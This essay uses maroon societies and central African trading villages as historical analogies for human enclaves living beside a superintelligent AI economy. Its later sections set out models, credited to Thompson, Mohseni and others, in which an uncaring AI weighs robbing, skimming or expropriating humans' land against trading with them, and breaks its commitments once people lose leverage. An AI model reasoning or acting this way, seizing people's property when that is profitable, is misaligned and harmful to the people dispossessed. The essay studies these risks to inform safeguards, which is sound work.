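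Winning it would be difficult, because billions of people could also offer something human-made. Sellers who can replace one another drive the price down, as in Mohseni's model. A community would do better with something only it could supply, such as a distinctive craft or a way of life that visitors wanted to see.

Jamaica's maroons already have a market of this kind. According to *Maroon Societies in the Caribbean*, outsiders' growing interest in maroon culture, and the government's use of it to attract tourists, make a maroon identity more likely to survive. But the villages are still at least as poor as most others in Jamaica's interior, and people keep leaving for towns and foreign countries. An enclave that relied on visitors' money to buy medicine would also have no way to make them return if they stopped coming.

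### An economy of people trading with one another

People could also ignore the cheap labour outside and keep trading among themselves. A baker could pay a teacher, who could pay a builder, who could buy bread from the baker. This could continue however little an AI charged for a loaf, as long as the builder kept buying from the baker. Maroon villagers lived somewhat like this, since they grew most of their food, built their own houses and generally paid no rent.

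This works only if the group controls the land, energy and materials it uses. Suppose 1,000 people rent their land for $5 million a year. They must earn an average of $5,000 each from outsiders, in competition with AI, before they can buy anything else. If AI companies bid the rent up to $50 million, each person needs $50,000. Trading with one another cannot help, because it only moves money around inside the community. Taxes and outside electricity bills cause the same problem if the community has to pay them in outside money.

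If the same people own their land and produce their own energy, they need outside money only for things they cannot make. Medicines and spare parts might cost $500 a person each year, or $500,000 in total. The community could plausibly earn that from crafts and visitors, or from investments its members made before they left. It could reduce the bill by reusing scrap metal and keeping old machines running.

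The community would also have to deal with cheap goods from outside. Suppose its shoemaker charges $60 a pair and a robot factory charges $1. Anyone who buys the factory's shoes saves $59, but the shoemaker loses a sale. This need not ruin the community, because the shoemaker can turn to other work, and members can spend no more outside than they earn or already own. But once their savings run out, land is what outsiders are most likely to want from them.

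A family that sold a field to a data centre might get far more than they could ever earn by farming it. The sale could make sense for them and still leave their neighbours with less food and fewer people to trade with. If enough families sold, the community's economy would fail even if nobody attacked it. The community could prevent this by owning its land in common, so that no member could sell any of it alone, provided that outside courts recognised the common ownership.

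## Rival powers, flight and refusing to produce

Owning land in common does not protect a community from a neighbour that ignores property rights and is strong enough to take what it wants. Such a neighbour might still hold back if the people it robs could move to a rival, if it wants to keep collecting what they produce, or if they have nothing worth taking. Maroons relied most on rival powers, and Le Maniel is the clearest example.

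### Le Maniel and the border

France and Spain shared Hispaniola, but the French colony had far more slaves. On the eve of the 1791 revolution, French St Domingue had about 500,000. In *Geographies of Subversion* (2022), Eddins puts the number in Spanish Santo Domingo, which lived largely from cattle, at 15,000 at most. Slaves who fled across the border cost French planters a great deal and helped the Spanish, who were short of workers. According to Queiroz's *Entre limites* (2011), Spanish officials welcomed fugitives for this reason and sometimes freed them to attract more.

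Le Maniel's people lived in the Bahoruco mountains, at the southern end of the border. Moreau de Saint-Méry's 1797 account, *The Maroons*, lists French attacks there over 75 years. Fifteen men spent 68 days in the forest in 1702, sometimes going four or five days without finding water. They killed three people and captured 11, but about 30 escaped. Later expeditions took 46 prisoners in 1728 and 32 in 1733. In 1761 the maroons danced behind a breastwork to taunt their attackers, who rushed forward into hidden pits of sharpened stakes. The stakes maimed 14 attackers, but the others killed or captured many maroons.

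In December 1776 the two colonies launched a joint expedition of 180 men, which cost 80,000 livres. The maroons' dogs barked the night before the attack, and everyone fled into woods too thick for the soldiers to enter. Some soldiers drank their own urine. When the soldiers returned with supplies and reinforcements, they found nobody, and within months the maroons were raiding again.

The maroons could wait across the border until they could go back to rebuild their huts and replant their gardens. According to deGroot and colleagues, Spanish merchants warned them of attacks to protect their own business selling the maroons' goods in the frontier towns.

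Flight still brought hardship. A community that crossed a border could escape capture but lose its harvest. Moreau de Saint-Méry reports that after the attack of 1777, the maroons wandered in fear of ambush and at times had only leaves and wild fruit to eat. Dysentery and then smallpox killed many of them.

### The settlement that failed

In 1782 a French settler named Saint-Larry tried to negotiate with the maroons. He had lived near the border since 1779, always on his guard, and had got to know the Spaniards who dealt with them. One of these Spaniards, Diego Felix, took the maroons gifts and invited them to a meeting. Fourteen armed maroons came. Their leader, Santiago, was a Black man from the Spanish side whom maroons had carried off 45 years earlier. He gave Saint-Larry 137 grains of corn, one for each member of the community.

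The talks lasted several years and led to a tentative agreement covering 125 people and Santiago. They would receive freedom and land in French territory. In return, they would stop raiding and would hunt down future runaways. But in February 1786 the maroons announced that they would not settle in the chosen place.

The French blamed the maroons' refusal on Spaniards who got food from them for almost nothing and did not want to lose their suppliers. This may be true, but the maroons also had good reason to refuse, because the plan would have put them in a fixed spot on French land, where soldiers could easily find them. If the French were right about the prices, though, the maroons were paying heavily for Spanish protection by selling their food so cheaply.

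Moreau de Saint-Méry claims that the raids then stopped, but Eddins says that later raids and clashes prove him wrong. Either way, new French settlers stayed away out of fear. Le Maniel supplied the Spanish settlers, and deGroot and colleagues conclude that these settlers also used their influence with the maroons to block French expansion.

The community eventually made terms with Spain instead. According to Esteban Deive's *El cimarronaje en la colonia española de Santo Domingo*, its members chose a site called Los Naranjos, at the foot of the mountains, in 1793. They left and scattered across the island in 1795, the year Spain ceded its colony to France, though Esteban Deive does not say whether this was why they left. By 1811, with Spain back in control, the governor reported that more than 100 families were living at Los Naranjos again.

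### When the rivals agreed

France and Spain fixed the border in the Treaty of Aranjuez in June 1777. A companion treaty called for action against the maroons because they harmed colonists of both nations, and it required the return of runaways.

This threatened Le Maniel's refuge, but Spain had promised to return runaways before. Its policy had shifted with its European alliances for a century, and officials in Santo Domingo often ignored their orders. Some pretended to be gathering fugitives for return and then sold them in the capital. In the early 1720s the governor invited the French to send a ship for 128 runaways, but as the captives approached it, Spaniards armed them and they revolted. Many Spaniards still did not comply after 1777. In 1788 a French marquis complained that they were returning hardly any runaways and that 6,000 were now living in the Spanish colony.

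The treaty affected Le Maniel mainly by making its land more attractive to French colonists. Once the border was settled, they wanted to plant there, which led them to seek an agreement with the maroons. Queiroz lists no major expedition after the one in 1777.

A change in Spain's aims did more to close the refuge. Yingling (2014), in *Imposed Immobilities, Seeds of Subversion*, finds that in the 1780s Spanish administrators envied St Domingue's wealth and set out to curb Black autonomy to revive their own economy. In 1790 the Crown forbade officials to free slaves who arrived from foreign colonies, an order Esteban Deive attributes to fear of the unrest in St Domingue. Santo Domingo had been a refuge partly because it was poor and had few plantations. As administrators tried to make it more like St Domingue, they had less reason to shelter people who had fled from there.

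### Why hosts took people in

Spain offered refuge to fugitives from British settlements too. In Belize in the 1780s, a few thousand slaves cut mahogany for a handful of British owners, working in small groups scattered through the forest. They could escape north across the Río Hondo, where the Spanish commandant offered them freedom and protection. The Spanish had given up effective control of Belize in 1783 but still wanted to harass the British. After Spain's American colonies became independent in 1821 and abolished slavery, many more slaves escaped there, especially to the Petén region of Guatemala.

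deGroot and colleagues think this easy escape made major uprisings in Belize less likely. An exit can therefore benefit the stronger side as well, by drawing off the people most likely to rebel.

Some hosts had religious motives. Fugitives from the French part of Hispaniola asked for sanctuary in Santo Domingo, and in 1679 the Spanish gave them a town, San Lorenzo. Landers, in *Franco/Spanish Entanglements in Florida and the Circumatlantic*, accepts that officials felt obliged to protect people who wanted baptism, but adds that the colony was short of people and needed the town to help defend it.

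Rivals could also use fugitives and then fail to protect them. In 1691 a Spanish spy encouraged slaves at Port-de-Paix, in the French part of the island, to rebel, promising that they would govern the district afterwards. The French discovered the plot and burned its two leaders alive.

On St Vincent, the Caribs at first returned runaways to the planters. Once they realised that Europeans wanted the island, they began to welcome runaways as help against a stronger enemy. So many came that they soon outnumbered the Caribs, who began to worry about them more than about the Europeans and invited British and French troops to remove them. The French invaded in 1719, but the maroons drove them off.

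In nearly all these cases the hosts wanted workers, defenders or a way to hurt a rival. Santo Domingo, for example, gained a worker from its rival St Domingue with each runaway.

### Thompson's model

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) asks whether similar incentives could restrain an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The AI in the model does not care about people and wants something they own, such as zinc. Thompson first assumes that people can defend themselves, then removes their protections one at a time.

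At first, people can punish theft, and they will if punishing it is less harmful to them than putting up with it. An AI that expects this will buy the zinc rather than steal it. In the next stage, the AI is too strong for people to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, some people will move to a rival that takes less, so it might "skim", taking little enough that they stay.

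In the third case, people have no rival power to flee to. The AI still has a lasting interest in what they produce, because if it takes everything this year, they will have less reason, and perhaps less ability, to produce next year. Thompson borrows this idea from Mancur Olson, an economist who studied why rulers tax people instead of robbing them of everything.

The same condition decides both of these cases. Suppose that taking everything brings the AI S in the first year and only s in every later year, while skimming or taxing brings it T every year. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it now places on one unit that it will receive a year later. It lies between 0 and 1, and a more patient AI has a higher one. Skimming forever is worth T / (1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). The AI holds back if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

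δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10. By skimming, the AI gives up 70 this year to gain an extra 20 in every later year. This is worthwhile only if δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. If δ is 0.9, skimming is worth 300 and taking everything is worth 190. If δ is 0.5, skimming is worth 60 and taking everything is worth 110, so the AI takes everything.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He also warns against proposals to make AIs safer by training them to care only about the near future. An AI like that might be less inclined to seek power, but if it had power anyway, it would have little reason to leave people anything.

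Thompson thinks the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. But patience protects people only if the AI would lose enough by robbing them. The table keeps S at 100 and T at 30 and changes only what the AI gets in later years.

| Yearly take after seizing everything (s) | Lowest δ at which the AI holds back |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
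| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 or more | None |

Once the AI can get as much without people's cooperation as with it, no amount of patience will make it hold back.

### Owners with a lasting interest

Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved people would have reason to give them food, health care and education if this raised their output over the long run. Planters in St Domingue had the same reason to keep slaves healthy, but many did not. The slave-trade figures in Eddins's *Collective Action and Revolution* (2022) add up to about 697,000 Africans landed on Hispaniola between 1676 and 1800. Yet St Domingue had only about 500,000 slaves just before the revolution, including those born there. Some had escaped or gained their freedom, but a gap this large suggests that deaths far outnumbered births.

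In the model, s stayed close to T because planters could buy replacements. Many owners also lived in France, and Moreau de Saint-Méry complained that some did not make sure their estates had enough food for the slaves. An owner's interest in future output does little for workers if the owner ignores them.

Even a strong interest in what a community produces protects only its production. A community that an AI kept alive for the zinc it produced might survive for generations without any autonomy.

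### Trading with bandits

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take what people have and no interest in their future. People can then keep almost nothing on hand and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance.

The idea comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), which uses the reports of about 20 European travellers in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Trading caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, visited villages in the interior to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export. The caravans controlled the supply of guns and could leave before anyone caught them, while most villages had no defences. Robbing a village would often have cost a caravan less than trading there.

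According to Leeson, villagers protected themselves by leaving the goods in the forest. A caravan that arrived with guns found little to steal. To get rubber, it had to pay in advance with cloth, tobacco or alcohol and come back later, sometimes after months or years. The villagers had usually used up the payment by then, so the traders could not take it back. Caravans that had paid a village in advance also wanted its people to stay alive, and sometimes punished other traders who wronged the villagers.

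Suppose a caravan can earn 60 by staying at home, or trade on credit and later receive goods worth 100. Waiting reduces their value to 100δ, so the caravan will trade if its δ is above 0.6. Now suppose a second village has livestock and slaves worth 80 to a thief. The caravan will trade there only if its δ is above 0.8. A caravan with a δ of 0.7 would trade with the first village and rob the second.

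Villages that could not hide their wealth charged visitors a tribute. Patient traders would pay it but impatient bandits would not, and Leeson sees the traders' payments as compensation for what the villages lost to bandits.

The timing supports his account. Travellers rarely mention credit in the first half of the century, when caravans mainly wanted slaves. Villages could leave ivory, rubber and wax in the forest until someone paid, but they could not do this with slaves, and credit became common as these goods replaced slaves in the trade. But hunters setting out for months might need payment in advance even if nobody threatened them, so the spread of credit does not prove that fear of theft caused it.

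Competition also mattered here. One traveller complained that villagers already had so much cloth that they either refused to sell to him or asked more than he could pay. Leeson notes that a caravan with no competitors could have paid people barely more than they would have had without trade.

### Land cannot run away

The villagers' strategy worked because the caravans needed them to find elephants and tap rubber. With machines that could do this work, the traders could have taken the ivory and rubber without paying anyone. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that people's output would be valuable to an AI that has better uses for its own time. But if the AI can mine zinc with its own machines at little cost, people can't threaten it by refusing to mine.

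Land and minerals stay where they are when people leave or stop working, so refusing to produce protects them no better than growing root crops would. Suppose an enclave could pay an AI 30 a year, but machines working its land would bring the AI 60 a year. With S still at 100 and a δ of 0.9, leaving the enclave in place is worth 300 to the AI and taking the land is worth 640. Thompson's condition then offers no protection, and the long life of a digital mind adds to the danger, because a more patient AI has even more to gain from taking the land.

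Refusing to produce a surplus could work very well on land that nobody wants. In Thompson's last case, an AI that does not want to trade ignores people who have almost nothing, because robbing them would take energy and attention that it can put to better use. Thompson counts this as a poor result for humanity, since people have only enough to live on. An enclave that grew its own food might be content with that result for as long as the AI did not consider its land worth taking.

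Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests people could pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they could pay with, unless they owned something the AI wanted and could not take.

### Would rival AI powers offer refuge?

Rivals of an automated economy would have few of Spain's reasons for taking people in. They would not need workers or soldiers. Taking people whose labour a competitor no longer used would not hurt that competitor, and would save it money if it had been supporting them. Thompson's model relies on some rival treating people better, perhaps because it wants less zinc or is more benevolent. If every rival wants the land and none needs the people, none has a reason to compete for the people.

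Some hosts could still have reasons to accept people. A democracy might take in refugees because its voters cared about them, or to embarrass a hostile government. A firm might sell residence to people who brought money or shares, which would mostly help those who left while they still had property.

Rivals could also agree not to compete for people, in which case Thompson treats them as a single monopolist. France and Spain tried this in 1777, but the agreement failed for years, largely because merchants and officials on the frontier pursued their own interests. AIs that reliably followed orders would undermine such agreements less often. An agreement between automated states to close their borders, or to return anyone who crossed them, might therefore work much better than the colonial treaties did.

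Crossing a border would also be harder. Le Maniel's people could disappear into a forest and return when the soldiers ran out of water. Drones could follow such a group to the border and keep watch on the land it had left.

Le Maniel kept French planters away from land that Spanish settlers did not want them to have, which gave it an advantage that did not depend on anyone needing its labour. Two AI powers that distrusted each other might likewise prefer a strip of farms between them to a row of the other's machines, and each might object if the other moved in. They would lose little by leaving an enclave there. But the enclave would be safe only as long as neither side thought it could take the whole strip and the two did not agree to divide it.

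## Treaties and whether they bind the stronger side

Le Maniel was safest while France and Spain distrusted each other, but it could not make that distrust last. A treaty might protect a weak community more firmly, because the stronger side commits itself in writing. In Jamaica, the peace of 1739 largely held for 56 years. Then the colony went to war with the largest maroon town and deported most of its people, although the colony's commander had sworn that they would not be deported.

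### What the Jamaican treaties contained

According to Sivapragasam, Governor Trelawny was willing to free the Leeward leader Cudjoe and anyone born in the woods, but not people who had run away from their masters. Cudjoe refused. The governor's council told Colonel Guthrie to press for concessions but to sign anyway on "the best Terms they can", and Cudjoe won freedom for all his followers.

Quao signed a treaty for the Windward Maroons and got worse terms on most points. The treaty is dated 23 June 1739, although Sivapragasam places it in 1740.

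| Subject | Cudjoe's treaty (Leeward) | Quao's treaty (Windward) |
|---|---|---|
| Recent runaways | Those who had joined in the past two years could go back to their masters or stay | Those who had joined in the past three years had to go back |
| Land | 1,500 acres | "A certain quantity" |
| Selling produce | With a magistrate's licence | With a ticket from a white resident of the town |
| Wild hogs, when maroon and colonial hunters met | Each side took half | The colonists took the hog |
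| White residents | Two | Four |
| Punishment by the captain | Anything short of death | Small crimes only |
| Leadership | Four named successors, then the governor's choice | Four named successors, then the governor's choice |

Both groups had to help fight rebels and foreign invaders, return future runaways, and cut roads to the plantations. They could not hunt within three miles of a settlement. If a colonist wronged them, they had to complain to a colonial officer or magistrate.

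Some of the harshest terms in Quao's treaty appear below his mark in the text that the Assembly ratified, which leaves some doubt about whether he agreed to them. They include the return of recent runaways, a white commander for each maroon company, and death for any maroon who enticed a slave away. The Assembly also paid for four white residents under Cudjoe's treaty, which mentioned only two.

The same laws set a £500 fine for anyone who seized a maroon or disturbed the maroons' land. This was a serious protection against planters who still claimed to own some of them. But the protection lasted only until the maroons committed a "manifest breach" of the treaty, and only the colony's own courts could decide whether they had.

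### Why both sides signed

The war had exhausted the colony, and Cudjoe's people were hungrier than the colonists knew. The colonists also feared that the maroons would find allies, and suspected that gunpowder and arms were reaching them from Spanish Cuba. During the talks, a British lieutenant met a Windward captain who had recently joined Cudjoe with 100 armed men, so the Windward maroons and Cudjoe's people might have been starting to fight together.

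A separate peace with Cudjoe removed that danger and left the Windward Maroons facing the colony alone. Sivapragasam thinks they then felt compelled to settle. He argues that maroon leaders wanted to secure freedom for their own towns and did not see themselves as liberators of all slaves, or even of one another's followers.

An article in the Jamaica Observer stresses that the treaties were negotiated and that their wording does not simply favour the British. This is truer of Cudjoe's treaty than of Quao's. The difference suggests that a weaker party gets its best terms while the stronger one still badly wants peace.

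### Suriname's treaties

The Dutch modelled their treaties of the 1760s on Jamaica's, according to deGroot and colleagues. The Dutch recognised the freedom of the Ndyuka, Saramaka and Matuari, who promised to return new runaways. The colony also delivered goods at intervals, including cloth, tools and gunpowder.

Regular deliveries had an advantage over a single grant of land because they let the maroons check every few years whether the colony was still keeping its word. They could also cause false alarms, as when the chief Adoe went back to war because the colony's presents never arrived.

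Suriname's maroons were less diligent than Jamaica's about keeping their treaty promises. They had plenty of land, so new runaways were less of a threat, and the maroons often tolerated them. When the colony asked for help against the Boni, the Saramaka and Matuari replied that they lived too far away to be concerned. The Ndyuka attacked the Boni only after the Boni had moved onto Ndyuka land, and made an agreement with them the same year. The colony complained, but it could do little to enforce a treaty deep in the forest, where distance also protected the maroons from its soldiers.

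### Families after the treaties

According to deGroot and colleagues, maroons under treaties earned bounties and military pay tax-free. Peace also let them spend less time on defence and more on farming and raising children.

Population counts from Trelawny Town, Cudjoe's main settlement, support this. Sivapragasam gives it 276 people at the time of the treaty, 414 in 1773 and 655 in 1795, or growth of about 1.5 per cent a year. In 1795 it had 133 men, 201 women and 321 children. Almost half were children, whereas nearly all the residents of a Cuban palenque were men.

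These figures are better evidence than a list of which communities survived, because they follow one town over time. But they cannot show how much of the growth was due to the treaty, since nobody regularly counted the town's residents during the war. Some of the growth may also have come from people moving in from elsewhere.

### Did the treaties confine the maroons?

Historians disagree about how much freedom the maroons gave up in return. Barbara Kopytoff, whose work deGroot and colleagues draw on, argues that the treaties damaged the maroons' internal politics. Once headmen lost the power to impose the death penalty, they had to rely on colonial courts, which were unlikely to hang someone for defying a maroon captain. Factions grew, although the British had wanted the headmen to keep order.

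In Sivapragasam's account, Mavis Campbell stresses outside pressure. She and several other historians argue that the colony used its resident superintendents to weaken maroon leaders and restrict their people, and that it supported planters who moved onto maroon land. Border disputes began within a year of the treaties. The land grants had looked generous while maroons could still hunt and plant far beyond them, but became much less so as settlers arrived.

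According to Sivapragasam, Helen McKee holds that powerful planters had to negotiate with strong maroon leaders throughout the second half of the century. He replies that this ignores how much authority the superintendents took over, and he writes that the British used peace treaties to conquer the maroons after failing to do so in battle.

But he also finds that the colony could not enforce every term of the treaty. Cudjoe's people were supposed to stay within the bounds of Trelawny Town, yet some of them founded villages elsewhere. In 1758 a captain called Furry built 14 houses and cleared 30 acres on a planter's land. The governor persuaded him to leave by promising compensation, but he was still waiting for it in 1770. The Assembly then set aside £150 for him and his men. In disputes involving the Windward towns and Accompong, the second Leeward town, the Assembly often sided with the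 maroons.

The colony ignored inconvenient clauses too. Quao's treaty named him leader for life and listed four successors, but by about 1746 the colony was backing Edward Crawford instead.

Both accounts can be right, because the treaties weakened the maroons' government more than they limited where individuals went. A family could live and farm fairly freely while its town lost the ability to choose its leaders. This loss mattered less while the colony was willing to settle land disputes, which it stopped doing with Trelawny Town in the 1790s.

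### How the Second Maroon War began

Cudjoe's treaty fixed the town's land at 1,500 acres, which came to about 5.4 acres per person in 1739 and about 2.3 by 1795. The surrounding parish of St James was also filling up, with 10 settlements in its southern mountains in 1776 and about 60 plantations there 14 years later. The revolution in St Domingue then destroyed many French estates, which made new sugar land in Jamaica more profitable.

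In 1792 the town's colonel, Montague James, asked the Assembly for more land, saying that the old land was rocky and worn out. Sivapragasam doubts that the land was that poor, since the population had more than doubled on it. Samuel Vaughan, an Assembly member whose estate bordered the town, persuaded the Assembly to refuse. Vaughan also got the superintendents John James and his son removed, though the maroons respected them and they had supported the maroons' requests. The inexperienced Thomas Craskell replaced them.

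In July 1795 a magistrate had two Trelawny Town men flogged for killing a planter's pigs. The town was furious, mainly because the men who flogged them were runaways whom the maroons had caught. The maroons expelled Craskell and asked for John James back. They also demanded land belonging to Vaughan and another planter, and threatened to destroy the two nearest plantations and kill the white people there.

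The local planters wanted to make concessions. Vaughan was now ready to sell some of his own land to the town, and Craskell offered to step down. But the new governor, the Earl of Balcarres, believed that revolutionary France was behind the unrest. Sivapragasam finds no evidence of this. French spies later admitted that they had failed to win over the maroons of Charles Town, at the other end of the island, and they did not mention trying to win over those of Trelawny Town.

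Local planters and magistrates advised six maroon captains to discuss their grievances in the capital, but when the captains set out, Balcarres had them arrested. Another 37 maroons, including Montague James, went to Montego Bay to seek peace, and the authorities imprisoned them too. The colony then sent two of these prisoners home to persuade the others to surrender. The two described how badly the colony had treated them, and the maroons burned their own houses and withdrew into Cockpit Country.

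### The fighting and the deportation

Trelawny Town got little help from other maroons. Accompong's maroons fought for the colony, which paid them weekly and later gave them more work hunting runaways. When an Accompong captain came to urge surrender, a Trelawny Town captain shot him and cut off his head. Most of the Windward Maroons stayed neutral, but the governor, Balcarres, later admitted that he had planned to lure warriors from the Windward settlement of Moore Town to Kingston and deport them.

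Runaway slaves gave more support. Some historians think no more than 200 joined Trelawny Town, but Sivapragasam thinks it could have been 400, well over twice the number of the town's own fighting men.

The colony had far larger forces than the maroons. deGroot and colleagues describe an infantry regiment of 1,000, several smaller units, militia and Black troops. An early history that Sivapragasam cites gives Balcarres 1,200 to 1,500 regular soldiers and several thousand militia, and other accounts give a total of 5,000. The maroons killed 65 soldiers in the first two weeks. Sivapragasam estimates from population records that only about 16 of Trelawny Town's people died in the entire war.

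The colony won by making it impossible for the maroons to keep fighting. Colonel George Walpole destroyed their crops and cut them off from water as the dry season began. The maroons were also running out of ammunition. During the earlier war they had bought powder from traders in the markets, but after the treaties they came to depend on the colony for it. The colony also brought in more than 100 hunting dogs from Cuba, which terrified the maroons.

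Just before Christmas, Walpole offered terms and swore to Montague James that the colony would not send his people off the island. On 28 December, Balcarres added the condition that everyone surrender by 1 January. Only three men and two boys surrendered in time. The rest distrusted the offer, and some had sick relatives to bring in. By mid-February, the colony held about 563 people in custody.

The length of the war depends on which surrender counts as its end. deGroot and colleagues write of a five-month siege, which fits the period from August 1795 to Walpole's terms. Other accounts give eight months, which includes the time until the last groups surrendered, around March 1796.

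Balcarres used the missed deadline to set Walpole's promise aside. The Assembly voted 21 to 13 to deport the maroons, and Balcarres shipped them to Nova Scotia without waiting for London's approval. Seventeen died on the voyage and 19 in the first winter, probably more than had died in the fighting. Survivors later moved to Sierra Leone. Up to 58 people from the town stayed in Jamaica, mostly because they had surrendered early or given up their maroon status. Walpole turned down a ceremonial sword from the Assembly, resigned his commission and protested in Parliament, but the deportation was not reversed.

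### The commitment problem

Trelawny Town had the better of the two Jamaican treaties, but good terms were not enough to protect it. One reason is what economists and political scientists call the commitment problem. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms because, even if it is sincere now, both sides know it will later be able to demand more.

This is why people in Mohseni's two-period model may halt AI development that could benefit both sides. Suppose people and an AI divide 100 units of output, and people get 30. Further development would raise output to 200, and if people then got 50, both sides would gain. But an AI that no longer needed people could leave them only 10. If people expect this and can still halt development, they will do so and keep their 30.

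People might continue if they thought the AI would probably keep its word. If they put the chance at q, they can expect 50q + 10(1 − q), which is more than 30 only when q is above one half. An AI that cared enough about people would also solve the problem by choosing to leave them a good share.

In Jamaica, peace helped shift the balance of power against the maroons. The roads they had to cut made their country easier to reach, and settlers moved into land that raids had kept empty. The maroons lost their independent supply of gunpowder. Separate treaties also gave each town a reason to stay out of another's war. A weak party should therefore consider how a treaty will affect its future bargaining position, as well as what it provides now.

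The commitment problem doesn't fully explain the war, however. The colony kept its peace with the other towns, partly because they were useful to it. One historian put the cost of the war at half a million pounds, while the colony sold most of Trelawny Town's land for little more than £1,000. Giving the town more land would almost certainly have been cheaper than fighting. But Balcarres mistook a local dispute for a French plot and went to war, even though the treaty was worth keeping.

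### Property and contract rights for AIs

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts. An AI with such rights could get what it wants through trade and would lose future trade if it cheated or attacked people. An AI without these rights has less to gain from peace.

They think that trade could stay worthwhile even if AIs became better than people at every task. An AI that wanted to find prime numbers might spend all its computing power on that and trade with people to have its servers maintained, perhaps offering a vaccine that was easy for it to make. They accept that this isn't guaranteed, and that people might be doomed if covering the Earth in solar panels were by far the most efficient way for AIs to get more electricity.

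Suppose trade with people brings an AI 10 units a year, and it values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit now. All its future trade is worth 100. If it could gain 60 by seizing people's property, it would do better to keep trading. But if new machines reduced the yearly gains from trade to 5, future trade would be worth only 50, and the AI would gain more by seizing the property.

Mohseni makes this objection in general terms. Repeated trade gives an AI a reason to keep its contracts only while it gains more from continuing to trade than from breaking them, and the gains from trade disappear as it stops needing people. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which might not need people or be threatened by them. Their proposal could make the transition safer, but it would probably not protect an enclave afterwards.

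An AI economy might still need property law for dealings among AIs, but Jamaica's history gives some reason to doubt that fear of undermining that law would stop the AIs from robbing people. The colony could take Trelawny Town's land while still protecting the owners who mattered to it. Planters relied on secure titles to their estates, but the colony treated the maroons' land as forfeited by rebellion, so loyal planters had no reason to fear for their own.

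### Who would enforce the terms?

A treaty protects the weaker side much less if the stronger side decides when the weaker has broken it. The maroons could complain to colonial magistrates, but no independent court could judge a dispute between them and the colony. The British government had the power to overrule Balcarres, but he deported the maroons before it could decide, and it later supported him.

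An enclave might do better if several countries guaranteed its territory. Each country would need a reason to act, and the guarantee would be much stronger if they all automatically penalized an attack on any one community. Jamaica's maroon towns had no such agreement, and Accompong was paid to fight on the colonial side. A guarantee would also have to work quickly, since a ruling made after people have lost their land may do little for them.

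Mohseni points out that once people have no leverage, any law that still protects them must be enforced by another AI or by a constraint built into the AI itself. If another AI enforces it, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. A built-in constraint is itself a form of alignment. Institutions can therefore shift the problem to a different AI, but they don't remove it.

If people still control the AI, keeping the promise depends on them. Trelawny Town's experience shows the risk of relying on whoever negotiates. Walpole apparently meant his oath, but he did not have the final say. An enclave would need a commitment from the people or systems that could order an attack, and that commitment would also have to bind their successors.

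### Setting terms while people can still halt AI

Mohseni recommends making commitments binding while people can still halt the move to more capable and independent AI. The terms would then reflect the leverage people have now. If people waited, they would be asking a much stronger party to limit itself.

For example, governments could allow a new generation of AI only after its developers had shown that it would respect certain human property even when taking that property would be profitable. If the developers could not show this, the halt would continue. This would be stronger than a promise of good behaviour, because people would not have to give up their leverage first. But it would require reliable tests, and the commitment would have to hold against an AI that might later outthink the people enforcing it.

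Only governments, and perhaps a few companies, could threaten to stop AI development. A farming community could not stop it alone, so it would need a state to include its protection in the terms. Competing countries might also be unwilling to stop, even if a joint agreement would make them all safer.

### Starting as citizens

People facing the rise of AI have a large advantage over the maroons because most are already citizens, and many own homes, land or savings. They can use existing courts and legislatures to protect an enclave before anyone has a strong reason to take its land. Colonial law treated most maroons as stolen property until they forced the colony to recognise their freedom. They had to bargain from outside the political system, and an Assembly elected by white settlers ratified their treaties.

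A constitution could, for instance, recognise a community's common ownership of its land, ban the land's compulsory purchase and guarantee the community access to medicines. Such protections would be easier to obtain while voters, workers and soldiers still had influence. But a later government could repeal or ignore them, so they would need people able and willing to defend them.

In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024), the economist Roger Myerson argues that property rights have depended on recognition by communities and local leaders since before states existed. A national government needs agents who put its interests above their local ties, but people with roots in a place will invest there only if they trust the state to protect them. On this view, the security of a title deed depends on the political relationships that support it.

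AI could weaken those relationships. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) divides workers into "networkers", who process information and could work from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who have to be present to look after local matters. AI could in principle replace any networker. Growth in networker jobs created a large, educated middle class in the twentieth century, which may have helped democracy to spread. Myerson fears that AI will reverse this by letting a few people direct much larger organisations. He wants societies to strengthen the local foundations of their political institutions before power becomes too concentrated.

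A ruler who needs thousands of officials to carry out an order to break a treaty has to worry that many will refuse. If AIs do the officials' work, keeping the treaty may depend on the goodwill of very few people. Local councils, courts and land offices with real powers of their own would give more people a chance to object.

Powerful neighbors can also endanger an enclave. In July 1795, the planters and magistrates near Trelawny Town understood the dispute better than Balcarres and wanted to settle it. But planters had created much of the pressure on the land, and most of them supported the deportation after the war. The maroons had no vote in the Assembly that refused their petition and later deported them. An enclave would therefore need a say in the institutions around it as well as self-government.

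Early protections must also allow for change. Cudjoe's treaty set the maroons' land at 1,500 acres, with no procedure for revising the figure, and within two generations the land per person had fallen by more than half. A fixed income could similarly fail an enclave if an automated economy drove up the price of energy or medicine. A right to specified amounts of such goods, adjusted for population, would hold its value better. Its drafters would have to settle the method of adjustment at the start, while they could still insist on one.

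## Co-optation

Legal protections are safer when the stronger side gains something from keeping them. For about a century after 1739, Jamaica's maroons helped the colonists put down revolts and catch runaway slaves, and most maroon towns kept their freedom and land. This was co-optation, or service to the stronger side in return for privileges.

Trade and alliance, like co-optation, involve doing something useful for a powerful neighbour. The service becomes co-optation when it strengthens the system that threatens the community or people like its members. Cuba's palenques were trading when they sold honey and beeswax, which did little to help planters control slaves. Le Maniel was an ally when it helped Spanish settlers keep out the French, who had attacked the community for decades. When a maroon took a runaway back to a Jamaican plantation, it was co-optation because it helped to keep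 slavery going.

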